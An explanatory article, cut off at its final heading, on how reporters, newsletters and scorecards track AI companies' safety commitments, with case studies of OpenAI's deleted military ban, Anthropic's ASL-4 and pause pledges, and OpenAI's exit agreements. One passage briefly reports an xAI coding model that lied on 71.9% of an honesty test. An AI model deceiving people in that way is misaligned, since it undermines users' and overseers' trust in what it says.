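# Investigative journalism and newsletters as trackers of AI company conduct

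## What there is to track, and who does it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety. They have said they will test their models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, guard the models against theft and, in the extreme case, stop work on a model they cannot make safe. When they made most of these promises, no regulator was responsible for checking them. Much of what the public knows about how the companies have behaved since then comes from reporters and newsletter writers who investigate particular cases, and from a few small projects that keep lists or grades.

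### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long. The signatories promised to red-team their models, which means having testers inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, reward outsiders who report flaws, and develop marks that identify AI-generated sound and images. They agreed to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft. Finally, they committed to research on societal risks and on problems such as cancer and climate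 change.

The sixth commitment is the most useful for checking up on the companies, because under it a company publishes a report with every significant new model. The report, usually called a system card or model card, covers the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing.

The promise was narrower than the announcement made it sound. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the companies meant it to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that for the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model.

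Sixteen companies then made a more demanding promise at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including companies outside the United States such as Mistral AI in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. Four more companies, including Nvidia, joined later. According to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

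A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would count as intolerable and to describe what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if nothing could bring its risk back below the threshold. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained the change and their reasons for it.

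Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, counted twelve such policies by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a typical example. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the safeguards must then be in place during development.

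METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. All twelve had provisions for updating the framework. A company whose conduct doesn't match its framework can therefore resolve the mismatch by changing either one, so outsiders have to track both.

### Why outsiders have to check

The White House and Seoul promises are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises that no law compels a company to make or keep. When the White House announced its commitments, O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press noted that the companies had not said who would audit the technology or hold them accountable. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did.

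They tried to do some of the checking themselves. They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the companies' own publications, up to the end of 2024, for evidence on each. The sixteen companies averaged 54%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero in this scheme means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. A company might guard its weights well but publish nothing about how, for security reasons. People who rely only on what companies publish therefore cannot distinguish this from a broken promise that the company kept quiet about. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer to let companies control their own scores. That choice is defensible for a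 scoring exercise, but it leaves out the kind of evidence that could show whether a promise was kept.

Some of the promises are now backed by law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. In the European Union, the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI places comparable obligations on the companies that sign it.

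The company still writes the framework and usually decides whether it has complied. Gallagher gives an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (2026), an article for the watchdog nonprofit The Midas Project. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and said the limit did not apply to a model meant for coding.

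The Midas Project campaigns for outside standards, so readers might discount its choice of cases, but some of the support for its view comes from inside the industry. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, said its earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors did not. Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. His account is evidence of a motive rather than of misconduct, but that motive is reason enough to want someone outside the company to check its conclusions.

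There is a reasonable case for letting AI companies write the technical rules, but it gives no reason to let them check their own compliance too. The companies know their systems best, and Gallagher reports policy writer Dean Ball's view that the technology changes too fast for legislators to set optimal standards.

### Three tasks

Tracking a promise means recording it, detecting any departure from it, and keeping the record current. These tasks call for different skills, and someone good at one may have no interest in the others.

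Recording is mostly clerical work. Somebody has to save the exact wording, the date and the names of those who agreed to it before the page changes or disappears. Wang and colleagues complain that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Government pages are not much safer. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is now on an archived site, with a notice that the site is no longer updated and some links may not work.

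Detecting a departure from a promise means finding a later text or later conduct that doesn't match it. A reader can find a sentence missing from a new version of a policy with little more than an old copy and patience. But when a company skips a test or never supplies the resources it promised, the evidence is normally inside the company, and someone has to bring it out.

Keeping the record current means rechecking it even when nothing dramatic has happened. Two copies of METR's web page *Frontier AI Safety Policies* show the small changes this can catch. The earlier copy lists Nvidia among the Seoul signatories without a safety framework and labels xAI's document "Draft". The later copy lists Nvidia among the companies with a framework and no longer has the "Draft" label. Without such checks, an accurate record goes out of date. AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, collected in September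 2024, names sixteen signatories, which was correct at the time, but the UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), gained new names in February 2025.

A news article can reveal that a company has not kept a commitment, but the article can then become outdated. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to. The following month, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) still reported this as the current situation. Without the Politico report, the public might have assumed that the testing was under way. But someone who reads it now learns only how things stood in April 2024. Finding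 out whether the three companies later gave access would take further reporting, which a newspaper has no particular duty to do.

### Newsrooms and dedicated trackers

Dedicated trackers are projects that keep an up-to-date record of companies' commitments or practices. Some, called scorecards, also grade companies against fixed indicators.

Grading companies gives readers a very different picture from listing their documents. METR lists which companies have a framework, and says that listing a document is not an endorsement of its substance. In early 2025, it listed xAI as having a draft framework. In the same period, The Midas Project (2025) released its Seoul Commitment Tracker, a scorecard of the original sixteen signatories, and placed xAI among ten that had failed to fulfil every component of the promise. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. The two sources are consistent because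 METR recorded whether a document existed, while The Midas Project judged its quality, which leaves more room for the grader's opinions.

When AI Lab Watch, a one-person website, announced its page of company commitments, it said the page had no connection to its scorecard. The site's author later wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that they didn't feel "great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

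The best-known scorecard is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers grade nine companies. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

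Most of the newsrooms and newsletters that track AI companies cover them as one subject among many, though two of the newsletters cover little else.

| Name | Kind | Part in tracking |
|---|---|---|
| The Intercept | Investigative news site | Noticed that OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its published rules |
| Fortune | Business magazine | Reported that OpenAI had not delivered computing power it had pledged to safety research |
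| Vox | News and analysis site | Obtained the exit agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign |
| Obsolete | Newsletter by Garrison Lovely | Compares companies' safety policies with what they later publish and do |
| Transformer | Newsletter founded by Shakeel Hashim | Follows AI policy and the companies' conduct from week to week |
| The New Yorker | Weekly magazine | Publishes long investigations that draw on interviews and documents |
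| Financial Times | Business newspaper | Reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests |
| The Washington Post | General newspaper | Reported employees' complaints of hurried testing at OpenAI |
| The Wall Street Journal | Business newspaper | Reports on decisions and disputes inside the companies |
| AI Lab Watch | Dedicated tracker and scorecard | Lists companies' commitments and, separately, grades their practices |
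| Seoul Commitment Tracker | Scorecard by The Midas Project | Grades the sixteen original signatories on the Seoul promise |
| List of frameworks | Dedicated tracker by METR, without grades | Links to each published framework and names signatories that have none |
| AI Safety Index | Scorecard by the Future of Life Institute | Grades nine companies on 37 indicators, in successive editions |

Newsrooms and trackers overlap more than a table can show. Newsrooms report the trackers' results to people who don't read scorecards. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) covered the previous edition of the Index for Fortune, and Axios covered the 2026 edition. The Midas Project publishes articles as well as trackers, and while preparing one of them it asked a Google spokesperson about a missing safety evaluation and followed up on the answer, much as a reporter would.

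## Finding dropped commitments by comparing published texts

A reporter can sometimes discover a dropped commitment by comparing the old and new versions of a company's policy, without speaking to anyone who works there. The Intercept used this method on OpenAI's ban on military uses in January 2024, and the newsletter Obsolete used it on one of Anthropic's safety promises in May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic itself announced the change that ended its pledge to pause development, but readers still needed help to work out what was different.

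### The method

A reporter first needs the old text. There may be a copy in the reporter's own files, a web archive, somebody's screenshot or the company's list of past versions. Some commercial services now save copies automatically. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) for OpenAI's ban on weapons development gives the time of capture to the second and a hash, a string of characters computed from the saved text. If somebody later alters the text, the hash will no longer match. Such a copy is good evidence of what the page contained at that moment, if the reader trusts whoever made it. It doesn't show exactly when the text changed, because that could have happened at any time between two captures.

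Software can find every altered word in seconds, which is enough when a company has changed only a few sentences. When the company has rewritten the whole page, nearly everything differs, and the reader has to work out whether an old rule still appears in different words. The comparison proves only that certain words are gone. The rule may still be in force if a broader one covers the same conduct, or the company may never have enforced it.

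The reporter next checks the changelog, where the company lists the changes it chose to point out to readers. If the changelog doesn't mention a deletion, the reporter can fairly report that, but the company may have explained the change in a blog post, an appendix or a redline (a copy of the document with the changes marked). The reporter has to check all of these places before calling a change unannounced.

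Then the reporter asks the company about the change. A spokesperson can point out a misreading or reveal what the company hopes to do under the new wording. The company's account of its motives is only a claim, and a refusal to comment proves very little. Finally, the reporter publishes both texts so that readers can judge the difference and the company can object to any errors.

A sentence can go missing because of different kinds of conduct. In a silent removal, the company deletes a commitment without telling readers, even if it says that the page has changed. In an announced amendment, the company states what it has withdrawn. In a reinterpretation, the company claims that the old words never meant, or no longer mean, what readers took them to mean. The difference matters for safety frameworks because the Seoul commitments allow only changes that the company explains publicly.

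### OpenAI's ban on military uses

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies, the rules its customers must follow, banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm". The listed examples included "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On 12 January, Sam Biddle's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* in The Intercept reported that the military example was gone. The new rules told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

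OpenAI disclosed that it had rewritten the page. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) still has an entry for that day, where the company says it updated the rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". Nearly three years later, the entry still doesn't mention the military. In its more informative entry for October 2026, OpenAI says it has set approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. According to The Information, the 2024 change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept's article appeared.

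Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, and that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He said nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems. When Biddle asked whether the new rule covered all military use, Felix declined to say.

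Felix was more forthcoming in a later email. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". This email probably arrived after The Intercept first published its article, because The Intercept added a statement from OpenAI on 16 January, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* summarises Felix's other answers but does not mention DARPA. The Decoder also printed screenshots of both versions of the policy, so its readers could check the deletion without relying on either publication.

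The email matters because the two texts alone could not show why OpenAI had removed the words. Felix's statement that the company wanted room to discuss national security work made it hard to believe that they were cut simply to tidy the page. Without that statement, tidying would have been a plausible explanation, since OpenAI had rewritten the whole page and the list of banned uses was long.

It is less certain how much the new wording allowed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology whom The Intercept consulted, thought that a ban on weapons alone would let OpenAI support military operations that did not directly involve weapons development. Biddle's own examples of such support were writing code and processing procurement orders. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, said the company had replaced a clear prohibition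 with an emphasis on flexibility and compliance with the law.

In practice, less may have changed than the two texts suggest. The year before, OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban. Biddle also found custom versions of ChatGPT that suggested US military personnel were already using it for paperwork. The usage policy set rules for customers, and OpenAI could have chosen not to enforce them. The Intercept therefore had stronger evidence that OpenAI silently removed an explicit ban from the text than for any claim about what the armed forces could do with ChatGPT afterwards.

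### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally sorted models and the safeguards they needed into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. In the first version, from 2023, the company defined ASL-2, which covered its models at the time, and ASL-3, the next level of risk. It left the higher levels undefined because it expected that definitions written so early would not last, but it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Writing each set of rules in advance would prevent the company from fitting them to a model it had already built and wanted to sell.

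On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, Garrison Lovely published "Exclusive: Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments" in his newsletter, Obsolete. He had compared the 2023 promise with the version of the RSP then in force and found no public definition of ASL-4, although Anthropic had announced that the new model did not need ASL-4 protection. Lovely disclosed that one of his funders had also invested in Anthropic.

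An Anthropic spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The levels now stood for increasingly strict sets of safeguards, and Anthropic no longer had to define each one in advance. The spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments whenever it liked. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold itself to account.

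Lovely had criticised Anthropic's version history for not flagging the removal of the promise. After publication, he added that a redline PDF linked from the same page did discuss it. He also added Anthropic's reply that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4, which describe the abilities that would make a model need stricter safeguards. Lovely answered that in 2023 the company had also promised to prepare "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was getting close to a threshold, and that the current policy did not include them.

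The first of these additions makes the word "quietly" in the headline less accurate, though how much less depends on where a reader would have looked. The changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the decision to 31 March 2025 and says plainly that the company would no longer promise to have evaluations for the next level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. Its reason was that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into separate levels, so the old approach would have added needless complexity. But on its web page of past versions, Anthropic described the March revision as "minor updates" and mentioned the commitment that replaced the old one, a general promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The list of versions that Anthropic later published has a redline for the May 2025 revision but none for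 the March one, so readers who want to see the promise removed have to compare the texts themselves.

Anthropic did not clearly break the promise. Under the 2023 text alone it did, since it activated ASL-3 safeguards without defining ASL-4 as it had said it would. But Anthropic had withdrawn the promise about seven weeks before the release, through its own procedure and with a written explanation. It also applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, before deciding whether Claude Opus 4 really crossed the threshold, so it is debatable whether the company had "reached" ASL-3.

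The precaution argument depends on the meaning of ASL. In 2023 the term referred to models as well as safeguards, and a model that had not definitely crossed the threshold was arguably not yet an ASL-3 model. From October 2024 it referred only to safeguards, which were certainly in place. Under the old meaning the condition may not have been met, while under the new meaning it was met after Anthropic had withdrawn the promise. Neither meaning makes this a clear case of a broken promise. "Amended" is the most accurate word, but it should not reassure anyone very much, because a company that can withdraw a promise a few weeks before it falls due is not really bound by it.

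Anthropic also reinterpreted its old promise somewhat. The spokesperson first said that the October 2024 revision had made the promise obsolete, but if that were the whole story, Anthropic would have had no commitment left to drop the following March. *Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), which announced the 2026 policy, says that Anthropic had intentionally left ASL-4 and the levels above it "largely undefined" and had "hoped to develop them in more detail" later, whereas in 2023 it had committed to define ASL-4 by a certain point. The announcement also confirms much of Lovely's reporting, because it describes the higher levels as still largely undefined nine months after his article.

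Comparing versions also showed that on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic recorded the change in the changelog and argued that the main biological risk came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a widely shared method for getting round the safeguards than from a theft. The company loosened the standard just before it had to meet it, but the dates alone don't establish whether the approaching release was the reason.

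### The end of the pledge to pause

Anthropic had once called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company said it would pause scaling or delay new models whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the commitment, stating that the company would not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had measures in place to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

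On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the entire industry should do, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. The policy requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that the company grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which outside experts will review in some circumstances.

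Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. In the announcement, Anthropic also said that its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, but a long laboratory trial had also produced ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It added that Washington had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had described as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that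 were easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These are serious reasons, and Anthropic explained them at length, but the word "pause" does not appear in the announcement. A reader could learn from it that the company had adopted "more realistic unilateral commitments" without realising that it had dropped its best-known one. The policy itself is more direct about the change. In it, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in the changelog, but the changelog has only two sentences on version 3.0, one calling it a comprehensive rewrite and the other linking to the announcement.

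TIME's headline was "Exclusive: Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge". Issuepedia's catalogue entry, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), records that TIME posted the article at 3 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the announcement. Anthropic's post gives the date but no time, so it is unclear which appeared first. TIME clearly had access that other outlets lacked, because company officials had explained the decision to its reporter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". "Exclusive" here meant an interview with the company about its own decision, which is useful to readers but different from finding a deletion that a company has not mentioned.

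Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* is a short item that takes its quotation from TIME. Its first sentence reports the news accurately, but the item then overstates the old rule by saying that Anthropic would have stopped training unless it could be "certain" that its AI would be safe. The policy had required only acceptable risk. The item also omits that Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. Both promises are weak, since Anthropic decides whether the conditions apply and admits that it will often lack the information to be sure.

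Other newsrooms looked for a connection to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. That same week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic rolled back its safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported both stories for CNN and cautioned that it was unclear whether they were related. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* presented the combination as "chilling". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* relayed an unnamed source's denial that the timing was related to the dispute, but said Hegseth wanted Anthropic to "reinstate" safeguards, the opposite of what CNN had reported.

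The published documents give some support to the denial. Duffy and Eadicicco report that the dispute was about AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and that Anthropic was refusing to give way on either. The RSP deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to separate policies, so changing it would not have given Hegseth what he wanted. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also dates one of the new roadmap's goals to 19 February, several days before Hegseth's ultimatum. The company must have been preparing the change by then, although earlier pressure could still have influenced it.

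Independent analysts read the policies more closely. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund compared the old and new versions and called the revision the most significant so far. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first".

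Some readers questioned whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause alone. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter granted that an earlier essay on such commitments had not explicitly mentioned a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read into it a hidden exception for cases where competitors did not pause too. Anthropic's own documents make it fairly clear that the commitment was unilateral. Anthropic said in an earlier statement that it was adopting the RSP "unilaterally", and it acknowledged in version 3.0 that the previous policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The change was an announced amendment of a real commitment, and defending it does not require reinterpreting the old text.

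Anthropic has since made its changes easier to follow. It revised the RSP four more times by July 2026, when it issued version 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), and published a redline with each revision. It also keeps an archive of roadmap goals that it has completed or substantially changed, with their original wording and target dates.

Trackers also have to watch what the company does. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company had dropped its general promise to pause nine months earlier, but had kept the option of doing so.

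## Leaked contracts: OpenAI's exit agreements

Comparing published texts could not uncover the contracts OpenAI gave to departing employees, because the company kept them private and anyone who signed one also promised to keep its terms secret. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the news site Vox, obtained copies and wrote two articles about them. Six days after the first appeared, OpenAI told most of its former employees that they were free to criticise the company.

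### The first signs

In the middle of that month, OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever resigned, as did Jan Leike, who led the company's long-term safety team with him. Other safety and policy staff had already left, and outsiders had begun to wonder why so few of them would talk. Leike's full resignation message was "I resigned". Several days later, he added that he thought OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

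One former employee, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, had been more open. He had written that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. On the forum LessWrong, a user called simeon_c suggested that funders should reward him for refusing to sign an agreement when he left. Kokotajlo replied that he had taken on no new obligations because he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, and that he had given up equity as a result.

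This was a public hint that OpenAI asked departing employees to exchange their silence for money, but readers couldn't tell how the exchange worked. One commenter guessed that Kokotajlo had lost only unvested equity, which an employee hasn't yet earned and would lose by quitting anyway. The guess was reasonable because companies rarely take back vested equity, and only someone who had seen the contract could show that it was wrong. simeon_c later thought it plausible that the thread had prompted Piper's reporting, but the thread contains no confirmation from her.

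On 17 May, Piper (2024) explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* why former employees had stayed silent. She had seen an exit agreement that barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all of their vested equity.

### How the agreement worked

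Much of what OpenAI pays its staff is equity that vests on a schedule, and employees generally think of the vested part as salary already in the bank. But because OpenAI was a private company, they couldn't sell their units on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell. One in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The wait can be uncomfortable even without a dispute. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his vested equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressing about what would happen to it.

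OpenAI's power over the units came from the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles its equity. Piper described them in her second article, which Vox published on 22 May. Under these documents, former employees would lose their vested units unless they signed a general release within 60 days. The company could also, at its "sole and absolute discretion", reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, and it had the same discretion over who could take part in a tender offer.

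OpenAI's general release went much further than the usual promise not to sue a former employer. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post from soon after the Vox articles, reproduces the main clauses. Departing employees agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and to make no disparaging or derogatory statements in a manner calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. Anyone who breached these terms would be liable for all damages OpenAI might incur, with no stated upper limit.

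A contract normally requires each side to give something. In the agreement Piper read, OpenAI offered to let departing employees keep their vested equity, which they had already earned. Companies often pay departing staff extra to sign such agreements, but employees who refused to sign OpenAI's risked losing past pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

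In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left the departing employees very little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". The incorporation documents allowed 60 days, so the shorter deadline was evidently OpenAI's choice.

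Most of them signed. One refused and took legal advice, and OpenAI sent him new papers. It dropped the warning that it might cancel his units and said instead that he would be ineligible for future tender offers and any other chance to sell that the company arranged. He would still own the equity but might never be able to turn it into money.

It is hard to tell from the agreement's wording how much it silenced people. A former employee who had moved to METR commented on the LessWrong post that, according to later legal advice, the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, and that they had always assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. They added that ordinary confidentiality agreements already prevented staff from revealing what they had seen inside the company. On this view, the non-disparagement clause affected only criticism based on public information.

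The legal point is fair, but public criticism from a former insider is still valuable. Someone who worked on a company's safety tests can, without disclosing anything confidential, tell readers which claims in a system card to doubt. Doubts about enforceability would also have been little comfort to a person with a week to decide, since testing them in court would have meant suing a company worth $86 billion.

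The LessWrong post probably overstated one part of the contract. It said that a clause against interfering with OpenAI's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors forbade almost anything that might harm the business. Jacob Hilton, who had been subject to one of these agreements, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people from stealing those relationships. An update to the post included his objection and said he might be right. His reading fits the wording better, but the case against the contract does not depend on the broader reading, because the next sentence of the clause banned disparagement.

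### What Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo told The New York Times, in an article the NZ Herald reprinted, that his vested equity was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up the vast majority of his net worth. In a LessWrong comment, he put it at about 85% of his family's net worth "at least", though he said it was unclear how to value the equity.

Together, the two figures imply that the family had at most about $2 million, and would have had at most $300,000 without the equity. TIME values the equity alone at about $2 million. The gap is not surprising, because nobody could know the units' price until the next sale.

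If Kokotajlo had signed, he would have kept units worth $1.7 million on paper but lost the right to criticise OpenAI for life. If he had signed and then spoken out, he could have lost the units and owed damages. By refusing, he risked losing the units but stayed free to criticise the company, as long as he didn't disclose the confidential information he had promised to protect when he joined. At the time he wasn't sure what he wanted to say, and he wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

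It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally took his units, or whether it would have let him sell them if the story had stayed private. Piper's first article said that he "had to surrender" the money, and he plainly believed that he had. OpenAI then said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and its later message to former staff covered people who had not signed. A forum user, simeon_c, claimed that Piper's reporting pushed the company to give the units back.

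### The executives' statements and the leaked papers

OpenAI did not comment in time for the first article. Afterwards a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled any current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." That doesn't answer her question, because the statement could be accurate even if the policy had just changed.

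On 18 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, repeated that OpenAI had never used it, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said the company had been fixing the paperwork for about a month and that any worried former employee could contact him. In a message to staff that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

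In her second article, Piper set these statements against hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Separation letter | The leaver had to sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice-president of people |
| Exit agreement | The leaver could not criticise OpenAI or reveal the terms, and kept vested equity in return | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |
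| Incorporation documents of the equity holding company, 10 April 2023 | Units vanished without a release, and the company controlled who could sell | Sam Altman |

Altman's signature shows that OpenAI adopted these terms on his authority, thirteen months before he said he had not known about them. The threat therefore had a basis in the company's own rules and was not invented by someone in the personnel department. Altman also had the chance to learn of the provision, so at a minimum he should have known about it, as he acknowledged.

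The signature does not prove that he read the clauses, remembered them a year later or knew about the emails and seven-day deadlines his staff gave people who resigned. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted. His statement was also ambiguous, since "this was happening" could refer to the provision's existence or to its use against particular employees.

Kwon's position looks more awkward. The letter with his signature put the condition in one plain sentence and was addressed to the people it affected. He might have approved a template and forgotten it, but it is still strange to say the team had "caught" a condition that the company was sending out under his name.

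Piper was fairly careful in her article, writing that the documents "complicate" the executives' claim and that it was hard to understand how they could have signed such papers without realising what was going on. Business Insider also kept close to the evidence, reporting what Altman had signed and that the Vox story questioned his account. Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know", which is more than a signature can show. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses had got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon apologised but did not directly answer the question.

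The other disputed claim was that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. This may well be true, since neither of Piper's articles identifies anyone whose units the company cancelled. But the threat had persuaded most departing employees to sign, even if OpenAI never carried it out. The claim would also have remained true if OpenAI had barred former employees from every tender offer, because they would still have owned their units.

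Vox asked whether OpenAI had used that tactic or planned to. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This would reassure someone who had moved to a competitor, but it did not help the man OpenAI had threatened to exclude for refusing to sign. Piper could not establish who had authorised that threat.

### The release

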